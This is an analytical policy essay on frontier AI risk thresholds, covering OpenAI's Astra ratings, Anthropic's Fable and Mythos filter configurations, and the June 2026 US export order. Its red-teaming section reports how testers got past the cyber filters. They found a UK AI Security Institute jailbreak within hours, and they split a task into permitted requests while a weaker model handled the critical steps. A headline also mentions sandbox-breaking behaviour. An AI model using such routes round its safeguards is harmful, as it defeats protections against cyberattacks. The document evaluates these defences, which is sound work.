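The boundary with the tier below is also vague. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition of High, which already covers a model that automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI could have argued from Irregular's results that Astra belonged in High. It took the stricter reading, which was the better choice on this evidence. A company under more commercial pressure could have defended the lower rating with the same documents.

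### How a scoring rule can decide a biology rating

A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI believes a main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, which people learn by doing experiments and working out why some fail. It therefore gives its models four tests of this practical knowledge and compares each score with an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts did.

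| Test | Expert-based threshold | Astra's score | Refusal-adjusted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | Above on both |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions on published procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | Below on both |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | Below, then above |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions on unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | Above on both |

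For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, which only about a fifth of them reached. The panels were small, with 36 virologists for the first test, 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on just two or three scores. The threshold for the 60-question test is instead the score experts got when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question.

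OpenAI has trained its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal earns no marks even if the model could have answered correctly. To avoid underestimating a model's capability, the company calculates an adjusted score that counts each refusal as a success. It describes this score as a conservative upper bound. The adjustment raises all four scores but changes the result only for the 60-question test.

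On 60 questions, a score of 63.33% is 38 correct answers and 90% is 54. The difference is 16 refusals. The 80% threshold requires 48 correct answers, so whether Astra meets it depends on how many of those 16 questions it would have answered correctly. The author, not OpenAI, calculated the two middle rows below.

| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Correct answers | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
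|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 38 of 60 | 63.3% | Below |
| Right at the guessing rate of one in four | 42 of 60 | 70% | Below |
| Left out of the test | 38 of 44 | 86.4% | Above |
| All right | 54 of 60 | 90% | Above |

Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 questions it refused right, or 63%, to reach the threshold. It got 86% of the questions it answered right, so it would probably have got ten unless it refused the hardest ones. Assuming that it would have scored at the guessing rate is right only if it knew nothing about the questions it refused, which seems unlikely. OpenAI's verdict on this test is therefore more believable than its figure of 90%.

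However, a model that refused every question would get an adjusted score of 100% without showing any knowledge of biology. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to its safety training. As companies get better at training models to refuse, the adjusted score will measure ability less well.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and tested Astra before release, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Another way to handle refusals is to test a "helpful-only" model, a version without the trained refusals. OpenAI did this for its tests of the Critical tier, which measure whether a model can predict the behaviour of altered proteins and viruses. On one of these tests, which has a threshold of 0.75, Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only model scored 0.45. The two versions also scored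 similarly on the other tests where OpenAI compared them, and no score reached a Critical threshold. A helpful-only score on the 60-question test would show how many of the 16 refused questions the model can answer, but OpenAI relied on the adjusted score there, which depends on guesswork about them.

Astra's adjusted scores are above three of the four High thresholds, and OpenAI concluded from this that the model should be treated as High. Its unadjusted scores are above two. OpenAI gives no rule for how many tests a model must pass, so it is hard to know whether two would have been enough. OpenAI also thinks the 60-question test and TroubleshootingBench may have become too easy to be informative and is considering retiring both, which would leave one test where Astra is above the threshold and one where it is below.

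Besides the tests, OpenAI uses laboratory studies, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, and outside evaluations. The rating is a judgement based on all of this evidence, though the precise thresholds can make it look more mechanical than it is.

### Rating a model as a precaution

OpenAI says Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology. Companies have used this kind of rating since at least May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards while still evaluating whether the model needed them. Anthropic explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold in biology.

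In cybersecurity, OpenAI went further and planned for a High rating before it had a model to rate. Its models' score on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes the company as saying it was preparing "as though each new model could reach" that level.

The case for precaution is that unnecessary safeguards are a less serious mistake than inadequate ones. If a company applies strong safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, some biologists and security researchers will have legitimate requests refused, but the company can relax the safeguards later. If it releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, it may learn of the mistake from an attack. Good evidence is also slow to collect. A laboratory trial with human novices takes months, and the company may release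 another model before it ends. A rule that required proof of danger before any safeguards would leave the newest models unprotected in the meantime.

The drawback is that people read "treated as High" as "shown to be High", an easy mistake to make with the Astra system card. In the card's summary of the ratings, OpenAI writes that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. A few paragraphs later, it writes that it is treating the model as High as a precaution and that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion. Someone who read only the summary would mistake a decision about safeguards for a finding about the model.

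OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology in 2025, then did the same for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Astra in September. The label also doesn't show whether the danger grew over that year or OpenAI became more certain of it. Once the safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to pay for the laboratory study that would answer that question.

A company could publish the tier without delay and say whether tests have shown the ability or have failed to rule it out. OpenAI did this for Astra's cyber rating in August, when it announced "cannot rule out" and "meets" separately, more than three weeks apart. In biology, it has used a single word for both cases.

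### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, so it has no equivalent of Astra's most important rating. Earlier versions named cyberattacks as a possible category but put off defining a threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without settling the matter.

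The lower biology threshold covers systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage. This is close to OpenAI's High. A model crosses the upper threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

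Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold on 26 May. The old text referred to models that "significantly help" threat actors to produce weapons far more destructive than anything in the past. In April, as Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic had conceded that many models already met that description if it was read literally, but argued that this reading did not match the risk it was worried about. Anthropic says it made the change to better track "the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

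The new text is better in one respect, because it describes the team, its resources and the human skill that the model has to replace. It also sets a higher threshold, and Anthropic introduced it after models had arguably passed the old one, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the change clarifies the rule or relaxes it. Reporting each model's result under both wordings for a while would help.

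Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It also does not specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It calls for a developer to make a "strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

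Despite the absence of a cyber threshold, Anthropic does cover cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework was written for California's SB 53 and also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI likewise has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers for the same threats. When a company says a model is below a threshold, it therefore helps to know which document sets that threshold.

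Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The company maps the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities that would make such harm possible. It has these levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the September 2025 version, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a model reached the cyber level if it could give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

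Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. There is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but none for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind also uses "alert thresholds", meant to signal when a model is getting close to a critical level. If a model reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level, the company deems its risk acceptable.

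| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical tiers | No threshold in this policy | A critical level only |
| Biology and chemistry | High for help to novices with known threats; Critical for help to experts with novel ones, or for doing the whole job unaided | One threshold for known weapons and one for novel weapons | A tracked level and a critical level |
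| Basis of the cyber line | What the model can do | None | Extra harm that the model's help would cause |

A model's uplift depends on what it is compared with, and the companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares models with the tools available in 2021 for its High tier in biology, while Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for its upper threshold. Because both baselines are fixed, a model's measured uplift does not fall when a rival releases an equally dangerous model.

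Competitors do affect what a company does after it rates a model. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. Anthropic's firmest commitments depend on whether it is ahead of its competitors and on how careful those competitors are. This is partly reasonable, since one company's restraint achieves little if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But several companies could each use the others' models to justify releasing models that none of them would have released first.

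### A proposal for common minimum thresholds

Anterola and colleagues would give every company the same minimum thresholds, which they call floors, and the same way of measuring them. A company could still set stricter ones. Their starting point for cyber and biological misuse is expected harm. For each route that an attack might take, they multiply three quantities:

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

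Here $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year by route $j$, $P_j$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h_j$ is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. A further factor adjusts for how the company releases the model. It is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for vetted customers and possibly higher for weights that anyone can download.

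Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a public model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the chance of success to 8%, the expected harm rises to $96 million, so the model adds $46 million. Restricting it to vetted customers, with a release factor of 0.1, would cut that addition to $4.6 million. The same weights can therefore be acceptable under one form of release and unacceptable under another, a difference that a threshold based on ability alone doesn't capture.

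The cyber floor uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, known as TLO. A model would reach the lowest floor, and need stronger safeguards, once its rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts in advance and allow 100 million tokens for each. The token budget is essential because models get further with more tokens, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million.

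No model from before 2026 had completed all 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed them in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten, although both averaged about 22 steps. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any restrictions on the stronger Mythos Preview had to come from a decision outside the policy. The proposed floor would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

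Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval to prevent one lucky result from deciding the matter. One lucky result still can, because the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. By the author's calculation, one completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which is enough to trigger the rule. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would therefore have about a 10% chance of triggering it in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If the lower end had to exceed 1%, a model would need at least two completions in ten attempts. But somebody would then have to defend the 1% figure, and they chose zero partly to avoid such arguments.

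Two higher floors would cover models that discover flaws on their own and models that break into hardened targets from start to finish, which are the abilities at issue in Astra's rating. The proposal suggests testing the discovery of flaws with a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, on which the best models had succeeded about 20% of the time. The proposal has no comparably definite test for breaking into hardened targets.

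Anterola and colleagues admit that their dollar estimates are much less certain than the floor. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime damage. State law uses a figure of $1 billion in its definition of catastrophic risk. To keep the added damage below that, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open service gives them. On these estimates, only internal use is clearly safe enough, though access for vetted customers might be if independent audits supported it.

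Almost every input is the authors' own estimate. The starting figure for cybercrime, $500 billion a year, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they cite no source for the release factors. They compare a yearly total with a legal figure that applies to a single incident. They also leave out how AI helps defenders. Yet about 73% of the added damage comes from phishing, common malware and similar crimes, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Without those crimes, the added damage would still be about $18 billion.

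They therefore make only one strong claim, that public access adds more than $1 billion in damage for every starting figure in their range. Varying the starting figure is a reasonable check on one uncertain input, but it doesn't test their guesses about how much AI increases the number and success of attacks, which matter just as much. The lowest floor is based on the change from no completed attacks to some, so it would hold even if all the dollar figures were wrong.

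They could not propose a number for biology. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the chance of completing the attack. Existing tests mostly measure the stages where information is the obstacle. Their examples include ProtocolQA, one of the four tests behind Astra's High rating. The later stages, where the potential consequences are greatest, have no generally accepted tests. A high score may therefore reflect a large improvement in one part of the process while the chance of completing an attack remains small, but there is too little evidence to tell whether this is the case.

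Outside testers could check the cyber floor now with a standard simulated network. Checking a company's claims about restricted access would be harder, because auditors would need its data on false identities, stolen accounts and successful jailbreaks. No public body has the power to impose a common floor. California can penalise a developer that fails to follow its own framework, but a company with a loose framework can comply by following it.

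## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, two names for one model

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public even though the company's main safety policy had no cyber threshold. It gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend or maintain critical software. ITPro names Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among the first partners. By early June, the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

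On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as "two configurations" of one model with the same weights. According to the company, they differ only in their safeguards.

### How the filters work

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to speed up a web server, and it does. If she then asks for an exploit against that server, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and she sees a notice about the switch.

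For cyber requests, the switch depends on a two-stage safety filter. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes while processing text (its activations), screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained to recognise misuse. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. When it blocks one in Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically. Developers using Claude's API get a refusal with a reason code by default, but they can turn on the automatic handover.

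Anthropic listed three areas for these filters at launch:

- Cybersecurity covers writing exploits and also the other steps of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network.
- Biology and chemistry covers most requests on either subject.
- Distillation covers attempts to collect Fable's answers in bulk to train a competing model, which its maker could then release without safeguards.

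The system card adds a fourth filter, against work that would speed up frontier AI development at other companies.

The biology filter is so broad because Anthropic no longer trusted its old one, which blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. One reason was a test with adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. That skill would be useful to a drug company, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

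Anthropic chose the wide margin because it wanted to release Fable quickly, and it accepted that the filters would catch harmless requests. Dianne Penn, a product head at the company, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

Neither restriction followed directly from a formal tier. In biology, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold but not its upper one, and said the judgement about the upper threshold was much less clear than for earlier models. For cyberattacks, Mythos 5 is in the lower of the two tiers in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. A model in that tier can help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete large operations. Anthropic nevertheless held back Mythos and filtered Fable because of the model's test results, so the public could use the model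 only with its hacking skills blocked.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, to catch attacks spread over many requests. It says it will not train models on this data and will log each time a person looks at it.

### A third configuration

Glasswing partners received the model with the cyber filters lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for a small number of biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry filters lifted and the cyber filters still on. Anthropic's launch post calls this second configuration Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

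This minor inconsistency shows how little the names specify. "Mythos" means that Anthropic has lifted some filters for a vetted user, but it doesn't indicate which ones. A security engineer and a virologist could both have Mythos 5 and get opposite results from the same two requests. Anyone classifying the product would need to know which filters had been lifted.

### Evidence that the public version holds

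In Anthropic's early data, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. Anthropic says Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos in the rest. The 5% figure measures how often the filters inconvenience users on average, not whether they stop an attacker. A biologist would also trigger them far more often than the average user.

The tests of offensive skill are more relevant. With the filters set to block requests instead of handing them over, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tasks. On ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that OpenAI also gave Astra, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. A user may therefore get some preliminary work out of Fable before being cut off. None of these tests involved attempts to evade the filters.

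A test on the Firefox browser gives an idea of how much ability Fable's filters block. Mythos 5 was given known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of Firefox's other defences removed, and produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable, saying the filters fire so consistently that Fable performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

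This conclusion compares Fable with a model that is already useful to attackers. CyberScoop noted that Opus 4.8 would still give Fable's users impressive dual-use cyber abilities, though not unique ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short offensive tasks despite that model's default safeguards. Most of the tasks were simple, but a finding that Fable gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 still doesn't mean that it gives attackers no help.

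Anthropic and outside testers also tried to break the filters. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all cyber tasks, would be the most serious failure because an attacker could reuse it from one task to the next.

| Test | Who ran it | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker, up to 400 turns per task | Anthropic | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Public bug bounty, about 1,000 hours | Gray Swan and Anthropic | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
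| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | Gray Swan and Anthropic | Fable 5 | No jailbreak |
| Expert attack on a Firefox flaw | Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | One working method, after five days spent adapting it |
| 30 publicly known jailbreaks | An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | No help with harmful single requests |
| Manual and automated attacks over a few days | UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Single questions answered within hours; partial success on longer tasks |

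The result Anthropic publicised most was that bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. They spent nearly all of those hours attacking Opus 4.8, which had the same separate filter model as Fable but a different probe, because each probe has to be trained on the model it monitors. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as a real attacker could. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back and try again, which makes its 5% success rate more informative, although the company wrote both the test and the filters.

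The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the final launch version of Fable's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, it found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time taken did not measure how Fable compares with other models.

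The institute's success with single questions is consistent with the unnamed partner's failure with 30 public jailbreaks, because a filter can stop every attack already in circulation and still fail against a new one. Anthropic expects its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. It hopes to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that they can be detected before anyone uses them widely. The institute partly succeeded in about that time, which suggests that Anthropic's expectation was realistic but that the filters barely met it. Later in June, another jailbreak prompted the US export order that temporarily suspended both models.

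### What the benchmark gap measures

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The *System Card* (2026) states that their weights are identical, but on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. They include computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. Anthropic averaged the results of 10 attempts per task for Mythos and 15 for Fable. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 to 2.8 points. The 5.1-point gap between the two scores is about twice that, so it could be due to chance but probably isn't.

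If the weights are identical and the difference in scores is not due to chance, the safeguards must be the cause. Anthropic doesn't give a cause alongside the scores, but the results for the first pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, also suggest this. Figures collected by R&D World (2026) show the two almost level on two software repair tests and tied on a computer use test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the benchmark, Mythos led by 88.0% to 84.3%. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, attributes that gap to the filters, citing the system card's finding that 20.9% of Fable's attempts switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

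Vals AI's independent evaluation *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the model still often refused tasks near biology and cybersecurity, so Vals AI tested it with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Fable scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if every task that used a fallback counts as a failure. These scores correspond to 227 and 211 successes in 267 attempts. The 16 additional successes came from the 23 attempts that used a fallback, a success rate of 70%, compared with 86% for the attempts Fable completed alone. Some of this difference may be because the filters happen to trigger on harder tasks.

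The gap on Terminal-Bench therefore mostly measures how much the filters hinder people doing legitimate technical work, rather than how much danger they remove. The difference of nearly 80 points between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test is much closer to an estimate of the danger removed.

### Narrower filters in the autumn

With version 5.1, Anthropic began letting all users look for flaws in source code. Fable still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software reaches users. This distinction is sensible because defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the compiled version. However, many attackers target open-source software, whose source code is public.

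Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin than it used for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks.

The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop doesn't show whether that is true, because a filter blocks less if it wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests and also if it misses more attacks.

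Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that flagged cyber requests in most apps still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. It also reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. The standard error on the same test in September was around four points, so the true gap could be several points in either direction, and the scores don't show that the filters now barely affect scientists' work.

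Access to Mythos has also widened. Organisations can now apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. Since September, Mythos has powered Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it, including those that have not been through cyber verification. They benefit from Mythos's skill at finding flaws but cannot directly ask it for an exploit. "Vetted users only" is therefore still roughly accurate for direct access to Mythos, but not for its use through Claude Security.

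Anthropic has also loosened the data retention rule. It is testing a system that monitors traffic stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention.

### Classifying the weights or the deployed system

If a regulator classifies the weights, Fable and Mythos belong in the same class. Executive Order 14110 took this approach, covering models regardless of their safeguards. The strongest reason for it is that the weights can still be used if the safeguards are removed. Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated state attacker could have a "significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, which do not include the filters.

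Safeguards also change while the product keeps its name. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic changed how its filter on AI development worked. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored the model in July with a new filter that blocks the jailbreak that prompted the export order in over 99% of cases. Anthropic later relaxed the biology filter. A customer who used "Fable 5" throughout the summer used several different systems built on the same weights.

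Labelling the weights alone has two serious drawbacks, however. A product that blocks exploit requests gets the same label as one that fulfils them. If that label restricted the model to vetted users, Anthropic could not have released Fable, and people would have lost a good coding assistant because of abilities they could barely use. Companies would also have less reason to build good safeguards, since safeguards would never lower a product's class.

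The other drawback is that, as models improve, everyday models can cross a line drawn at a restricted model's ability. In November, Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published software flaws its models could find again. September's restricted model, Mythos 5.1, found 78.3%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. On this test at least, Anthropic was relying on safeguards to keep Opus 5.5 suitable for the public, as it was with Fable.

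Classifying the deployed system avoids both problems and matches what most people can do with the product, since few customers will spend days developing a jailbreak. But testers have to examine the system as attackers would use it, possibly in combination with other models. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers did get one by splitting the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable added little, but it did not present this as a test result.

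It is better to classify both the weights and the product, because different duties depend on each. The classification of the weights should determine how well a company must protect the model from theft and how closely it must monitor its own staff's use. The classification of the product, with its filters in a stated configuration on a stated date, should determine who may buy it. Anthropic already tests in roughly this way. It measured Mythos 5 with the safeguards off to judge the model's abilities, then attacked Fable 5 with them on to decide whether to release it to the public.

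A product label of this kind would have to expire whenever the company significantly changed the filters. Fable 5 would have needed a new product label in July and another when Anthropic relaxed the biology filter, while the label on its weights stayed the same. This would mean more paperwork than a single label, but repeating the tests would take much less work than testing a new model, because only the filters would have changed.

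## The June 2026 export order and the secret US threshold

In June 2026, the US government announced a voluntary system for reviewing powerful AI models. Ten days later, it used export law to restrict two such models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order treated them alike, although Fable had strong filters against cyberattacks and only vetted partners could use Mythos. The voluntary system depends on a cyber threshold that the government keeps secret.

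### From the executive order to the return of access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order directs federal agencies to design a framework through which developers can show the government their most capable models before release. It states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

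Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* summarises the letter as requiring the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Formally, Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement, and Anthropic had no licence.

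The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian student in Boston also counted as a foreign national. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under export control. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

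The model with fewer safeguards thus came back first. That makes sense if the government was judging the users, because it could approve the organisations that received Mythos but not the members of the public who used Fable. It also means the order's effect on each model had little to do with how that model would respond to a request for an exploit.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, with a new filter against the reported bypass. Mythos at first returned only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence but was still coordinating with the government about access for its other partners.

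### What Commerce claimed the power to control

The 12 June letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, uses these to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS can send one confidentially, without first asking for public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter, by contrast, applied to every foreign national in the world.

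Commerce cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

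The military intelligence ground fits the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the provision concerns users from a defined set of countries, and that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the government's worry a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

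It was also unclear what Anthropic would be exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered whether the export would be the weights, the model's outputs or access to the running model.

Weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because they are the technology itself. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled the export of some weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A control on Fable's weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers. Rozenshtein warned that those employees might include researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about.

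Outputs might count as "technology", which the law defines to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working attack code could arguably qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that they were necessary for.

Controlling access required the largest change in Commerce's position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Its supporters would have had little reason to propose it if BIS already had that power.

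Commerce could still rely on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that answering a prompt is a "release", because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce might reply that foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The essay responds that the rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

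This is a good reading of the existing rules. But distillation can transfer useful abilities much more cheaply than most reverse engineering can. That is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it doesn't expand Commerce's current authority.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after access returned. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never decided whether access to a model is an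 export, so the outcome does not stop Commerce from sending another company a similar letter.

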